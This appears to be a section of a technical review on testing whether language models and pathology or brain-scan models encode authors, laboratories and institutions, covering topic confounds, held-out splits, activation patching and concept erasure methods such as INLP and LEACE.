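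A better test would use conversations whose wording reveals less about the user. When Garg trained the wording classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. This leaves more room for an activation probe to outperform the classifier, but Garg gives no probe scores for that split. Papers may be easier to work with, because researchers don't write methods sections to reveal their university.

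### Probes of scientific models

Most probes of scientific models for information about a paper's origin have used encoders, which are models such as SciBERT that turn a text into a representation instead of continuing it. *MIReAD* (2023) includes a probe in which a linear classifier chooses a paper's journal from 200 possibilities, using an encoder's representation of the title and abstract.

| Encoder | Further training | Journal identified |
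|---|---|---|
| BERT (general) | none | 4.7% |
| PubMedBERT (biomedical papers) | none | 1.4% |
| SciBERT (scientific papers) | none | 11.5% |
| SPECTER (SciBERT trained further) | citations between papers | 23.7% |

Training on papers did not reliably help, since PubMedBERT did worse than general BERT. The probe read only a special token at the start of the text, and training a model to fill in hidden words does little to put a summary of the paper there. Averaging over all the tokens might have given higher scores.

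*MIReAD* points out that journals specialise, so a journal's name is a precise label for its topic. It compares the encoders only with each other, not with a word-count baseline. SciBERT's 11.5% is therefore evidence that a literature-trained model's representations distinguish some journals, but the probe may have detected only subject matter. Ruling that out would require comparing papers on the same topic from different journals.

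SPECTER's extra training gives papers similar representations if one cites the other. Researchers often cite their own papers (about 11% of references in Bauersfeld and colleagues' data), so this training should also make the representations of an author's papers more similar. According to *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023), the search engine Semantic Scholar uses SPECTER's representations to help work out which papers belong to which author.

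Its successor, SPECTER2, learned about authors more directly. In *SciRepEval*, Singh, D'Arcy and colleagues (2022) trained it on several tasks, including ranking papers by the same author as close to each other. Their benchmark also uses a linear probe to predict the highest h-index among a paper's authors. An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. *SemCSE* (2025) ran both tasks on SciBERT and several other scientific encoders. However, a probe could predict h-index without information about particular people if prominent researchers tend to work on certain topics or write more polished abstracts.

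Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, come closest to probing for institution or country. They trained encoders from scratch on papers, patents and some educational web text, so the models are not purely scientific. They then used linear probes to predict from a patent's title and abstract whether its owner was a firm, an individual or a public body, whether that owner was American or foreign, and whether it had venture capital. They used another probe to predict whether a scientist who also holds patents had written a given paper.

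Across the 12 classification tasks in this benchmark, the basic SciTBERT models averaged between 64.1 and 67.0 out of 100, while SciBERT and a similar encoder trained on web text up to 2024 both averaged 65.7. Scientific training made little difference on average, but half of these tasks don't involve who owns or wrote the document, so the results for ownership alone could differ. Gebhart and Funk also split the patents by year without keeping each owner's patents together, so the same company could appear in both the training and test sets. A probe could therefore label a company's test patents as American based on that company's training patents.

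Gebhart and Funk trained a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, using only text available by then. These models would suit a more careful test, because a tester can choose papers that a given model can't have memorised.

Models of tissue images also encode which institution an image came from. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) trained two small models on the same images, one without labels and one to identify types of cancer. A classifier could identify the institution more accurately from the representations of the model trained without labels. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten larger models of this kind. The institution signal probably comes from stains and scanners, so it is little evidence that models know about people. But language models also learn mostly without labels, which might lead them to keep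 incidental information about a text's source.

A probe finds only what the tester thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns to rebuild each representation from a small number of active "features", and the tester looks at which texts activate each one. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied this method to representations of arXiv papers and found features for scientific concepts, humorous writing and critiques of scientific theories. A tester could look for features that are active mainly on one university's papers. This test would also need a floor, because a feature for a subject that only one university studies would also be active mainly on that university's papers.

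None of these results comes from a next-token model trained only on papers, but the neuroscience GPT-2 would make a good test case. A tester could run the university probe on the from-scratch version, the version trained first on web text, and a copy with random weights, using the same papers and floors. Any advantage of the from-scratch version over the random copy would have to come from the neuroscience papers.

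## Separating author and institution from topic

A probe can identify the right laboratory from a paper's topic alone. Suppose Ito's and Brandt's laboratories publish equally many papers, and 80% of Ito's and 20% of Brandt's are about sleep. A probe that detects only whether a paper is about sleep can predict "Ito" if it is and "Brandt" if it isn't, and it will be right 80% of the time. Because of this topic confound, the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model has learned about the two laboratories.

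A tester can expose the problem by matching topics, for example by using 100 sleep papers and 100 papers on other subjects from each laboratory. The probe labels all 200 sleep papers "Ito", which is correct for half of them, and it does no better on the rest, so its accuracy falls to 50%. A test on sleep papers alone would also need equal numbers from each laboratory, because Ito's laboratory wrote 80% of the sleep papers and a probe that always gave the label "Ito" would otherwise score 80%.

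Real probes probably detect a mixture of signals. Suppose a second probe recognises something distinctive about the laboratory in a quarter of the papers and relies on topic for the rest. On ordinary papers it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8, or 85%, which looks barely better than the 80% from topic alone. On matched papers it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%, which is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

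The same split works in bits. If the representation R reveals the topic Z, then its information about the author or laboratory A has two parts:

$$I(A;R)=I(A;Z)+I(A;R\mid Z)$$

Choosing between two equally productive laboratories takes one bit of information, and in this example the topic provides 0.28 bits. Topic-matched tests are meant to measure the second term, and how well they do so depends on how finely topics are defined.

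### Comparing authors in the same field

In *HALvest-Contrastive*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2024) built a large test of this kind from HAL, a French open-access repository. The full collection has 778,000 papers, and the test uses English passages from 13 fields. Each item has an anchor passage, a "positive" from a different paper by the same authors, and a "negative" by other authors in the same field. The model has to rate the anchor as more similar to the positive than to the negative, so guessing is right 50% of the time.

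Bylines don't show who wrote which passage, so an "author" here is the exact set of people on the byline. For example, Ito and Brandt together count as a different author from Ito alone. In about 51% of the triplets, the author is one person.

To check how much topic information remained, Kulumba and colleagues tried BM25, a standard search formula that scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. They also made an easier version of the test, in which the positive could come from the same paper as the anchor if the authors had no other paper.

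| Method | Version of the test | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 8 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | easier | 68.2% | 79.3% | 89.1% |
| BM25 | different papers only | 60.2% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Model trained without author labels | different papers only | 79.7% | 85.1% | 88.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on author labels | different papers only | 82.3% | 88.1% | 90.8% |

The word-matching score on the harder version is 68%, still well above chance, and it reaches 78% with longer passages, so "collapsing" is too strong a description by Kulumba and colleagues. Their fields are broad enough that a word-matching program can still tell apart two authors in the same field, for example if Ito writes about sleep and the negative is a neuroscience paper about pain.

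On four-sentence passages, RoBERTa closes about 62% of the gap between BM25's score and 100%. The true share could be lower, because a word-count classifier trained on the task might score higher than BM25 and so be a better baseline.

The model trained without author labels is more relevant to literature-trained models, which usually have no such labels either. It learned to match a passage to the text around it, and it scored within three points of RoBERTa. The scores could mean that a model picks up authors' habits without being trained to, or that it can still do well on the test by recognising a specialised subject.

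An analysis of errors suggests that subject matter still strongly affects the results. Kulumba and colleagues had one of their best models search 1,000 passages for the one by the anchor's authors, and it ranked the right passage first 21% of the time. Of the wrong passages it ranked highly, 61% came from the same field as the anchor, whereas 20% of random pairs shared a field. But 11% to 12% of the wrong passages in the top 20 also shared an author with the anchor, while none of 500 random pairs had an author in common.

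All of these models learned the task from general encoders or from passages selected for it. None was a language model trained only to predict scientific text.

### Following authors into other fields

A stricter test uses triplets in which matching by topic gives the wrong answer. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* includes such triplets among 148 from HALvest chosen for experiments on the models' layers. The triplets fall into three tiers, and all the passages are about 130 tokens long. In the first tier, the negative comes from the same field as the anchor and shares no authors with it. In the second, the negative's team shares at least one author with the anchor's. In the third, which is the stricter test, the positive comes from a different field and the negative from the anchor's own field.

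The three models start from ModernBERT, a general encoder, and differ in how they compare passages. One averages each passage's representation before comparing them, another compares individual tokens, and the last compares pairs of tokens. The table shows how often each model ranked the negative higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Tier | Triplets | Averages | Tokens | Pairs of tokens |
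|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same field, no shared authors | 50 | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Teams share an author | 50 | 44% | 36% | 34% |
| Same authors in another field | 48 | 12.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

With only 50 triplets, a failure rate of 44% is indistinguishable from guessing. Suppose the anchor and positive are by Ito and Brandt, and the negative is by Ito and Okafor. If Ito wrote all three passages, the model has no difference in style to find, and it may have failed only because it recognised Ito. It would also fail if it had recognised Ito's usual subject. Either way, a good score at telling unrelated teams apart is weak evidence of whether a model can distinguish the people within a team.

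The last tier is the best evidence in HALvest that authors leave traces beyond their subject. A model judging by topic would choose the negative, yet the two better models chose it only twice in 48 triplets. However, all the triplets come from only ten sets of authors. Researchers who publish in two fields also often use the same method in both, so the models may have recognised the method rather than the author. A statistician's papers on hospitals and on crops, for example, may use the same statistical model and much of the same vocabulary.

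In *AIDBench*, Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) gave general chat models a similar test using articles by 13 *Guardian* writers. Two articles by the same writer were always on different topics, while two by different writers were always on the same topic. Out of 100 pairs of each kind, GPT-4-turbo judged about 51 of the same-author pairs and 18 of the different-author pairs to be by one person. Baichuan2, another chat model, judged nearly every pair to be by one person. The newest models are much better at naming authors, so these results mainly show that it is hard for a model to pass this test by recognising topics.

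Even this design depends on its topic labels. The *Guardian* articles are labeled politics, society, UK, world or books, and an article about British politics could fit under either politics or UK. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) uses the term "topic leakage" for the general problem, in which supposedly new topics resemble the old ones and so inflate scores. It recommends measuring how similar the topics are and keeping a set that overlaps less.

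### Choosing between experts on one topic

Gloire and Mitra varied the candidates instead of the text. They gave general language models a paper's title and abstract, along with the names of five possible authors, and asked for a confidence score for each name. They then added candidates to a "suspect set", starting with the highest score, until the set held at least half of the total confidence.

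The wrong candidates were either random researchers or people who had published on similar topics. Gloire and Mitra found these topic experts through Semantic Scholar recommendations and through OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The last column below shows how often a random set of the same average size would include the true author.

| Judge | Wrong candidates | True author in set | Average set size | Random set |
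|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | random researchers | 84% | 1.82 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 | experts (Semantic Scholar) | 62% | 1.95 | 39% |
| Llama 3 | experts (Semantic Scholar) | 58% | 1.83 | 37% |
| Llama 3 | experts (OpenAlex) | 52% | 1.78 | 36% |
| Graduate researchers | experts | 22% | 1.94 | 39% |

Just over half of Qwen's advantage over a random set disappeared when the other candidates were experts on similar topics. The further fall to 52% is partly due to a change of model, since Llama started from 58%. The paper's text gives the OpenAlex set an average size of 2.78, and a random set that large would do better than the model. But the paper's table gives 1.78 at this threshold and 2.00 at a higher one. The figure of 1.78 is almost certainly right, because sets can't shrink as the threshold rises.

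The models did about equally well whether the target was a paper's most published author or its least published one, so an author does not have to be well known for a model to succeed. But a junior author may have published almost nothing before the models' training ended, so the models may have succeeded partly by ruling out the better-known candidates.

The human comparison is much weaker than it looks, because the researchers did worse than random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers judged five machine-learning papers each, for 100 judgements in total. Their first choice was right 11% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The true author was among their top four choices 61% of the time, compared with 80% for guessing. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

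People who knew nothing about the candidates would have scored at chance, so something must have biased these participants against the right answer. They may have preferred famous names, or the scoring may have ranked the true author last when candidates tied on confidence. Gloire and Mitra conclude that the models detect signals that people can't. Until someone explains the human scores, it is safer to compare the models' first choices (37% to 42% correct among experts) with the 20% expected from guessing.

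### Held-out groups, baselines and deletions

Random splits let a probe match a test paper to a training paper by the same people. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) measured how much a similar shortcut matters in pathology. They trained image models to predict 58 features of cancer patients, such as tumour stage and mutations, from microscope slides. They then compared ordinary splits with splits that kept each hospital's slides together.

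Keeping each hospital's data entirely in either the training set or the test set lowered AUROC by 0.069 on average and by as much as 0.291. The models could predict 56 of the features with ordinary splits, but they could no longer predict 20 of those when the test hospitals were new. For those 20, the models had apparently learned characteristics of the hospitals that correlated with the disease.

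Holding out laboratories has the same benefit for papers, but it doesn't remove the effect of topic. If Northern University is strong in sleep research, its new laboratories will probably study sleep too. A tester also can't hold out authors if the probe has to identify them, because a probe can't identify someone who wasn't in its training data. The usual alternative is to test whether two papers share an author, using only authors absent from training. BM25 does this well without any training, so topic remains a problem there too.

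Holding out years prevents a different error, in which the model has memorized a paper's byline. Gloire and Mitra tested on papers from 2024 onwards, after their models' training data ended, and removed any that resembled earlier arXiv preprints. When they checked 200 of the remaining papers by hand, they found that one had an earlier version elsewhere. But researchers change subjects over time. If a probe trained on Ito's old papers fails on the new ones, the reason may only be that Ito has stopped studying sleep.

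A text-only baseline, such as word counts, shows whether the model provides any information about authors beyond the wording, but not whether the wording identifies them by topic or by style. If word counts and a probe of the model both identify 60% of authors, both might be detecting topics, or both might be detecting that one author writes "whilst" and another "while". To tell these apart, the tester also needs a baseline that uses topic alone.

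Deleting some clues to the author or institution usually leaves others. Bauersfeld and colleagues found that a reference list often identifies the author even without self-citations. Deleting a scanner's name from a methods section leaves its settings, which may identify the scanner just as well. The more a tester deletes, the less the text resembles the model's training data, so a low score may just mean that the model can't process the altered text.

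Another option is to remove topic from a paper's representation by subtracting the average representation of all papers on the same topic. A pathology study suggests that this would leave much of the topic information in place. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) subtracted each hospital's average from a model's representations of stomach-tissue slides. A simple classifier could still identify the hospital for 71% of slides, down from 91% before the subtraction. Always choosing the largest hospital would be correct for 52%. Subtracting averages doesn't remove differences in how the representations vary around them.

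### Whether to remove topic at all

Researchers choose their subjects, so topic is evidence about them as well as a possible confound. A colleague trying to guess who wrote an anonymous paper would use Ito's interest in sleep, for example. Removing topic completely would leave little except habits of style, and a model could learn a great deal about researchers without learning those habits.

In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) give an idea of how much a tester would lose. They tried to link anonymous peer reviews to the reviewers' own papers, using papers with published replies to reviewers. A typical review had 414 candidate papers, all from the same broad area. Their system, which combines several encoders with a general chat model, ranked the right paper first for 35% of reviews.

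In the original reviews, content provided 1.12 bits of information about which paper was the reviewer's, and style provided 0.43 bits. Identifying one of 414 equally likely papers takes 8.7 bits. After a chat model paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, content still provided 1.09 bits, but style provided only 0.17.

Even the style figure probably partly reflects topic, because some of it came from an encoder that read the unedited text. Wang and Luo also tested three other encoders designed to recognise authors. All three lost most of their accuracy when placeholders replaced citations, numbers and technical terms, which suggests that they had mostly been recognising topics. Simple measures of sentence structure and common words lost less accuracy, and on the masked text they put the right paper in the top ten 19.5% of the time, compared with 5.3% for guessing.

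Gloire and Mitra's results raise the same issue. They think their models recognised how researchers frame problems, and give the example of two people who both study classification, one interested in robustness and the other in efficiency. We could call that difference an intellectual signature or just a narrower topic. If the tester chose only candidates who study robustness in classification, the difference would no longer help the model tell them apart.

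A model that knows what a particular auditor cares about is a greater safety concern than one that knows the auditor uses semicolons. Testers should therefore keep topic in some tests, but shouldn't count it as knowledge of a person unless the model connects the two. One way to check is to report scores against random authors, authors in the same field, and authors working on the same question. Another is to give the model Ito's earlier papers and see whether it can use them to predict Ito's next subject better than it predicts other sleep researchers' next subjects. A model that knows only that sleep research is moving towards memory would make the same prediction for everyone.

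### Hospitals, scanners and organisations

Institutions need separate treatment because a model can identify them from their equipment and procedures as well as from their research topics. A model that recognises Northern's scanner may have learned nothing about Northern as an organisation, such as whom it hires or what it rewards. The clearest example is models trained on medical images, which encode hospitals very strongly despite having no text to learn from.

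Howard and colleagues trained networks to identify which hospital had supplied a cancer slide, with an AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so differences between patients explained little of this performance. Hospitals also differ in how they preserve tissue, how long they stain it and how they scan it. Standardising the colours, or even converting the slides to grey, left AUROC above 0.85 for every cancer.

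Newer pathology models learn from huge collections of slides without hospital labels, but they still encode which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* tested ten of them on images from five medical centres and five types of cancer. A linear probe on one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the type of cancer 83% of the time. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 chose the wrong type of cancer, the closest misleading image came from the same centre as the image being classified in over 95% of cases. If centres made no difference, that figure would be about 20%.

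*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) found the problem to some degree in all 20 models examined. Correcting the images or the representations reduced the resulting errors but did not eliminate them.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared the influence of biology with that of the medical centre. For each image, they measured the distance to the nearest images with the same biology from other centres, and to the nearest images with different biology from the same centre. On their main dataset, biology had the stronger influence on a typical image in 13 of 20 models. The share of images at least as close to the same-centre images as to the same-biology images ranged from 13% in the best model to 99% in the worst.

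A tester could apply this method to papers by comparing a paper's distance to papers on the same topic from other laboratories with its distance to papers on other topics from the same laboratory. This would show which influence is stronger, but the weaker one could still be present. Grisi and colleagues could identify the centre with 91% to 100% accuracy in every pathology model, including those where biology was the stronger influence. They got 91% from a model trained on ordinary photographs, so a model can pick up the signal without being trained on pathology.

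Nor does it need any training. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, probed brain-scan models for which of six sites had produced a scan. The sites included Yale, New York University and Caltech, so this was in effect a probe for institutions. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores were:

| Input to the probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Model trained on about 41,000 brain scans | 0.948 |
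| Model trained on CT scans | 0.926 |
| Same network with random weights | 0.956 |
| Scan shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, with no model | 0.95 |

The scans already contained information about which university they came from, and removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis hardly changed the scores. Without the last two rows, a reader could easily conclude that training had taught the models to recognise universities. In a methods section, the equivalent information would be a scanner model, a standard dose, or an ethics statement copied from a university template.

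To separate an organisation from its equipment, a tester needs cases where the two don't coincide. Suppose Northern has scanners A and B, Southern has only A, and a probe is trained on scanner A papers to recognise Northern's work. If the probe also recognises Northern's scanner B papers, it is detecting more than the scanner. If it labels every scanner A paper the same way, it is detecting equipment. House style can still identify Northern's papers whichever scanner was used, so recognising them shows only that they have something in common.

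### Researchers who change institution

Researchers who change institutions provide another way to separate the effect of the author from that of the institution. Suppose Ito moves from Northern University to Southern University. A tester has trained a probe to identify a paper's university, using only papers by other people. If the probe still assigns Ito's papers to Northern after the move, it is probably detecting Ito's subject or habits. If it switches to Southern, it is detecting something that changed with the move.

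Subjects and writing styles also change over time, so the tester should compare Ito with similar researchers who stayed at Northern. If the probe's average probability for Southern rises from 10% to 45% for Ito's papers and from 10% to 15% for theirs, the move accounts for about 30 of the 35 percentage points. This assumes that the probability for Ito's papers would also have risen by 5 points without the move.

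That condition may not hold. Researchers often move to work on something new, and they gain new colleagues who help write their papers. They may also bring students and equipment, which would hide a real difference between the universities. Brain-imaging researchers can avoid some of these problems by scanning the same people at several sites. According to Rahbar, an earlier study that did this found that differences in equipment and in the people recruited each had effects about as large as those of the psychiatric disorders under study.

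Nobody appears to have used researchers who changed universities to test a model trained only on papers. The test would take fairly little work, because publication records already show who moved and when. The most useful papers might be the first few after a move, which often report experiments done at the old university. With the bylines removed, a probe that assigns these papers to the old university is probably detecting where the experiments took place, while one that assigns them to the new university is more likely detecting where the authors wrote them up.

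## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can find information that the rest of the model ignores. Suppose a later layer predicts an experiment's result from one weighted sum of the representation h, v · h, and a probe recognises Ito's laboratory from another, w · h. If v · w = 0, moving h along w changes the probe's output but not the prediction, so the prediction doesn't use the information about Ito that the probe finds. Comparing the probe with a floor can't show whether the model uses the information, as Garg acknowledges, because a probe can beat every floor by reading information the model ignores.

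Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a real example in BERT, a general language model. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they removed this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. The scores are so high because BERT's input included the words it was predicting. They suspect that BERT had already used the information in an earlier layer and no longer needed it. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much the property mattered for predicting words.

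To test for use, a tester can copy in activations from another input or erase the property, and see whether the output changes.

### Activation patching

In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, from May 2026, Kulumba and colleagues patched encoders that they had fine-tuned to recognise authors on HALvest-Contrastive. These models should score the anchor passage as more similar to the positive, by the same authors, than to the negative. Patching takes three passes through the encoder:

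1. In the clean pass, the encoder processes the positive, and the tester saves its activations at every layer.
2. In the corrupt pass, the encoder processes the negative.
3. In the patched pass, the encoder starts on the negative, but at one layer the tester replaces its activations with those saved from the positive. The remaining layers then finish the calculation.

If the patched pass gives a score close to the clean one, the activations at that layer contained what the model needed to recognise the authors. The usual measure is

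$$\text{recovery}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{corrupt}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

If the positive scores 0.80, the negative 0.50 and the patched pass 0.74, recovery is 0.24/0.30, or 80%. But if the positive scores 0.801 and the negative 0.800, a change of 0.002 counts as 200%. Kulumba and colleagues therefore relied mainly on rank recovery, which only checks the order:

$$r^{(\ell)}=\frac{1}{|T_+|}\sum_{t\in T_+}\mathbf 1\left[s^{(\ell)}_{\text{patched}}(a_t,p_t)>s^{(\ell)}_{\text{patched}}(a_t,n_t)\right]$$

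T₊ is the set of triplets that the model ranks correctly without patching, ℓ is the patched layer, and a, p and n are the anchor, positive and negative. The result is the share of triplets still in the right order, and chance is 0.5.

The paper's description of the patched pass must be incomplete. If the tester replaced every activation at a layer, the rest of the calculation would match the clean pass, so patching at any layer would restore the clean score. The reported recovery is near or below chance in many lower layers, so the tester must have replaced fewer activations or measured something else. The differences between models are therefore easier to trust than the exact layer numbers.

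### Where attribution models use authorship

The two models differ only in how they compare passages. The one that averages tokens found 12% of the matching passages in its top 20 results, while the one that compares individual tokens found 49%.

One possible explanation is that the averaging model had lost the details of people's writing style. To check, Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes to predict features such as word length, punctuation, common function words and citation density. Compared layer by layer, the probes predicted these features about equally well from every model. At best, they explained about 58% of the variation in word length, both with each fine-tuned model and with E5, a general encoder not trained to recognise authors. Because the probes predicted style rather than authorship, the models could still differ in other information about authors.

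Patching did show a difference between the models. In a sample of 148 triplets, Kulumba and colleagues found that rank recovery first passed 0.75 at layer 10 in the averaging model, and at layer 16 or 15 in the models that compare tokens or pairs of tokens. They attribute the gap to how training adjusts the network. With averaging, each of a passage's m tokens gets 1/m of the training signal, and information about the authors is useful only if it remains after averaging, so the network has to gather it early. When the model compares tokens, only the best-matching ones get a training signal, and later layers can keep refining them individually.

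Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying clean activations into a corrupt pass tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupt activations into a clean pass tests whether they are necessary. In their example, restoring a single neuron brought back the right answer, but corrupting any of three components destroyed it. Kulumba and colleagues' claim that patching shows where authorship becomes causally necessary is therefore too strong.

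Patching can mislead in other ways too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that other pathways may be just as sufficient as the one a tester found. If a model recognises Ito both from cited surnames and from the choice of mice, corrupting only one clue may not change its output. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the copied activations may be incompatible with their new context, so testers should include control patches of unrelated states.

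The more important limit is that Kulumba and colleagues trained these encoders to match authors, so the encoders had to use information about authorship to do well. Patching only located where they used it. A model trained to predict scientific text might never use it. E5 is closer to an ordinary model, but Kulumba and colleagues probed it without patching it. Their results therefore don't show that ordinary scientific models use information about authorship.

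### Erasing the author

Concept erasure removes a property from the representation, so that a tester can see what the model does without it. Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, begins by training a linear probe for the property. The tester removes the direction that the probe relies on, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats this until no probe beats always guessing the commonest label. For a single direction w, the projection is

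$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Suppose a representation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for papers on sleep and −1 for papers on pain, and the second is 0.8 for Ito's style and −0.8 for Brandt's. As before, 80% of Ito's papers and 20% of Brandt's are about sleep, and the rest are about pain. Ito's average representation is then (0.6, 0.8) and Brandt's is (−0.6, −0.8).

Mean projection, a simple way to choose w, uses the difference between the two authors' averages, which points along (0.6, 0.8). For one of Ito's sleep papers, h is (1, 0.8), so w · h is 0.6 + 0.64, or 1.24, and w · w is 1. Subtracting 1.24 × (0.6, 0.8) from h leaves (0.26, −0.19). Doing the same for every paper gives both authors an average of (0, 0).

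Equal averages are all that linear erasure needs. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear classifier trained with any of the usual losses can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average representation. Their method, also called LEACE, achieves this with the smallest possible change on average:

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}PW(h-\mu)$$

Here μ is the average representation. W rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that varies with the author, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. To erase part-of-speech information from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information.

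In a test they call amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues erased a property from a model and measured how much worse the model did at its main task. Almost any change to a network does some damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As another control, they gave the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its last step. If performance recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

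Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test on BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Before any erasure, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

| Property erased | Method | Projections | Words correct | After random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical role | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
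| Detailed part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Detailed part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Basic part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Basic part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Using INLP to erase grammatical roles from BERT did severe damage, but random erasure did even more, so the result is no evidence that BERT uses those roles. Erasing them with LEACE had a much smaller effect, which random erasure didn't reproduce. A tester who used INLP to erase 40 universities could easily mistake the resulting damage for evidence that the model uses them. LEACE would remove at most 39 directions to erase the same universities.

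Erasing a property at one layer may not be enough, because later layers are nonlinear and can turn leftover information back into a form the model can use. Belrose and colleagues therefore also erased parts of speech at every layer, fitting each eraser after applying the ones below it. In Pythia-160M, a general model not much larger than the neuroscience GPT-2, this raised the prediction loss from 0.90 to 2.79 bits per byte, while random erasure raised it to 0.99. But nearly every word depends on grammar, and few are likely to depend on who wrote the paper. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on much narrower concepts.

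### Erasing topic by accident

If authors write on different topics, the direction that separates the authors also partly separates the topics. The table continues the example of Ito and Brandt. Its last column shows the result of erasing only the difference between authors who write on the same topic.

| Paper | Original | Author erased | Author erased within topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ito, sleep | (1, 0.8) | (0.26, −0.19) | (1, 0) |
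| Ito, pain | (−1, 0.8) | (−1.02, 0.77) | (−1, 0) |
| Brandt, sleep | (1, −0.8) | (1.02, −0.77) | (1, 0) |
| Brandt, pain | (−1, −0.8) | (−0.26, 0.19) | (−1, 0) |

Ordinary erasure weakens the topic information here, lowering the first number's average for sleep papers from 1 to 0.41. If the model then predicts results less accurately, that may be because it can no longer distinguish sleep papers from pain papers. Ordinary erasure also doesn't fully hide the author, since the first number among sleep papers is still 0.26 for Ito and 1.02 for Brandt. Erasing within topics avoids both problems, although the topic itself still provides some evidence about the author.

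*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same effects in a model of chest X-rays. The researchers wanted to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the signs of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Erasing the tube information with LEACE lowered a linear probe's AUROC for a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, while erasing it within each diagnosis lowered the AUROC only to 0.865.

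He and colleagues also prove that the conflict is unavoidable when the two labels are related. No representation can then hide one label from linear classifiers both overall and within each group while keeping a linear signal for the other. After either kind of erasure, a stronger classifier that knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.77, down from 0.87. The later layers of a scientific model might likewise keep using an author signal that a linear probe can no longer find.

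A tester should erase the differences between authors within each topic from the model's internal representations, then compare the drop in performance with that from a control erasure. Erasing random directions is a weak control, because the model may barely use most of them. A better control is to shuffle the authors' names among papers on the same topic and erase the resulting differences with the same method. If the erasure based on real names hurts performance no more than the one based on shuffled names, the test gives no evidence that the model was using the author.

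### What models represent and what they report

A chat model's answers can also fail to reflect information in its representation. *Represented but misread*, by Jochen Laubrock (November 2026), measures this gap on the question of whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. No model had to identify a particular author. Laubrock compared six general base models with their post-trained chat versions.

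The table gives the median d′ across models. A d′ of 0 is equivalent to guessing. At a d′ of 1.35, a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text 83% of the time. When d′ is negative, the human text gets the higher score more often than the AI text does.

| Texts | Probe | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat messages | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
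| Newspaper segments | 2.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

A bias towards answering "human" can't explain negative scores, because it would shift every text equally and leave their order unchanged. Some models' answers must have tracked properties of the texts that were associated with the wrong answer. However, simple word counts separated the texts as well as the probes did, so the probes don't show that the models had computed anything sophisticated.

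With the same prompt, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average fell in all six model families, but only slightly in two. The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. Laubrock made 18 comparisons with each of three prompts, and only eight showed a decrease with all three.

Laubrock then patched activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version. In the Apertus model, d′ on the textbook summaries was 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the text itself into the base model at layer 16, halfway through the network, left d′ at 0.43. Copying its activations for the question that followed the text lowered d′ to −0.42. By the middle of the network, the change was in how the model used the text to answer. In lower layers, the activations for the text also carried part of the change.

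Post-training can also narrow the gap. For negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes on the Apertus base model identified every true statement, but the model's own answers had a d′ of −0.88. After fine-tuning, its answers were also perfect.

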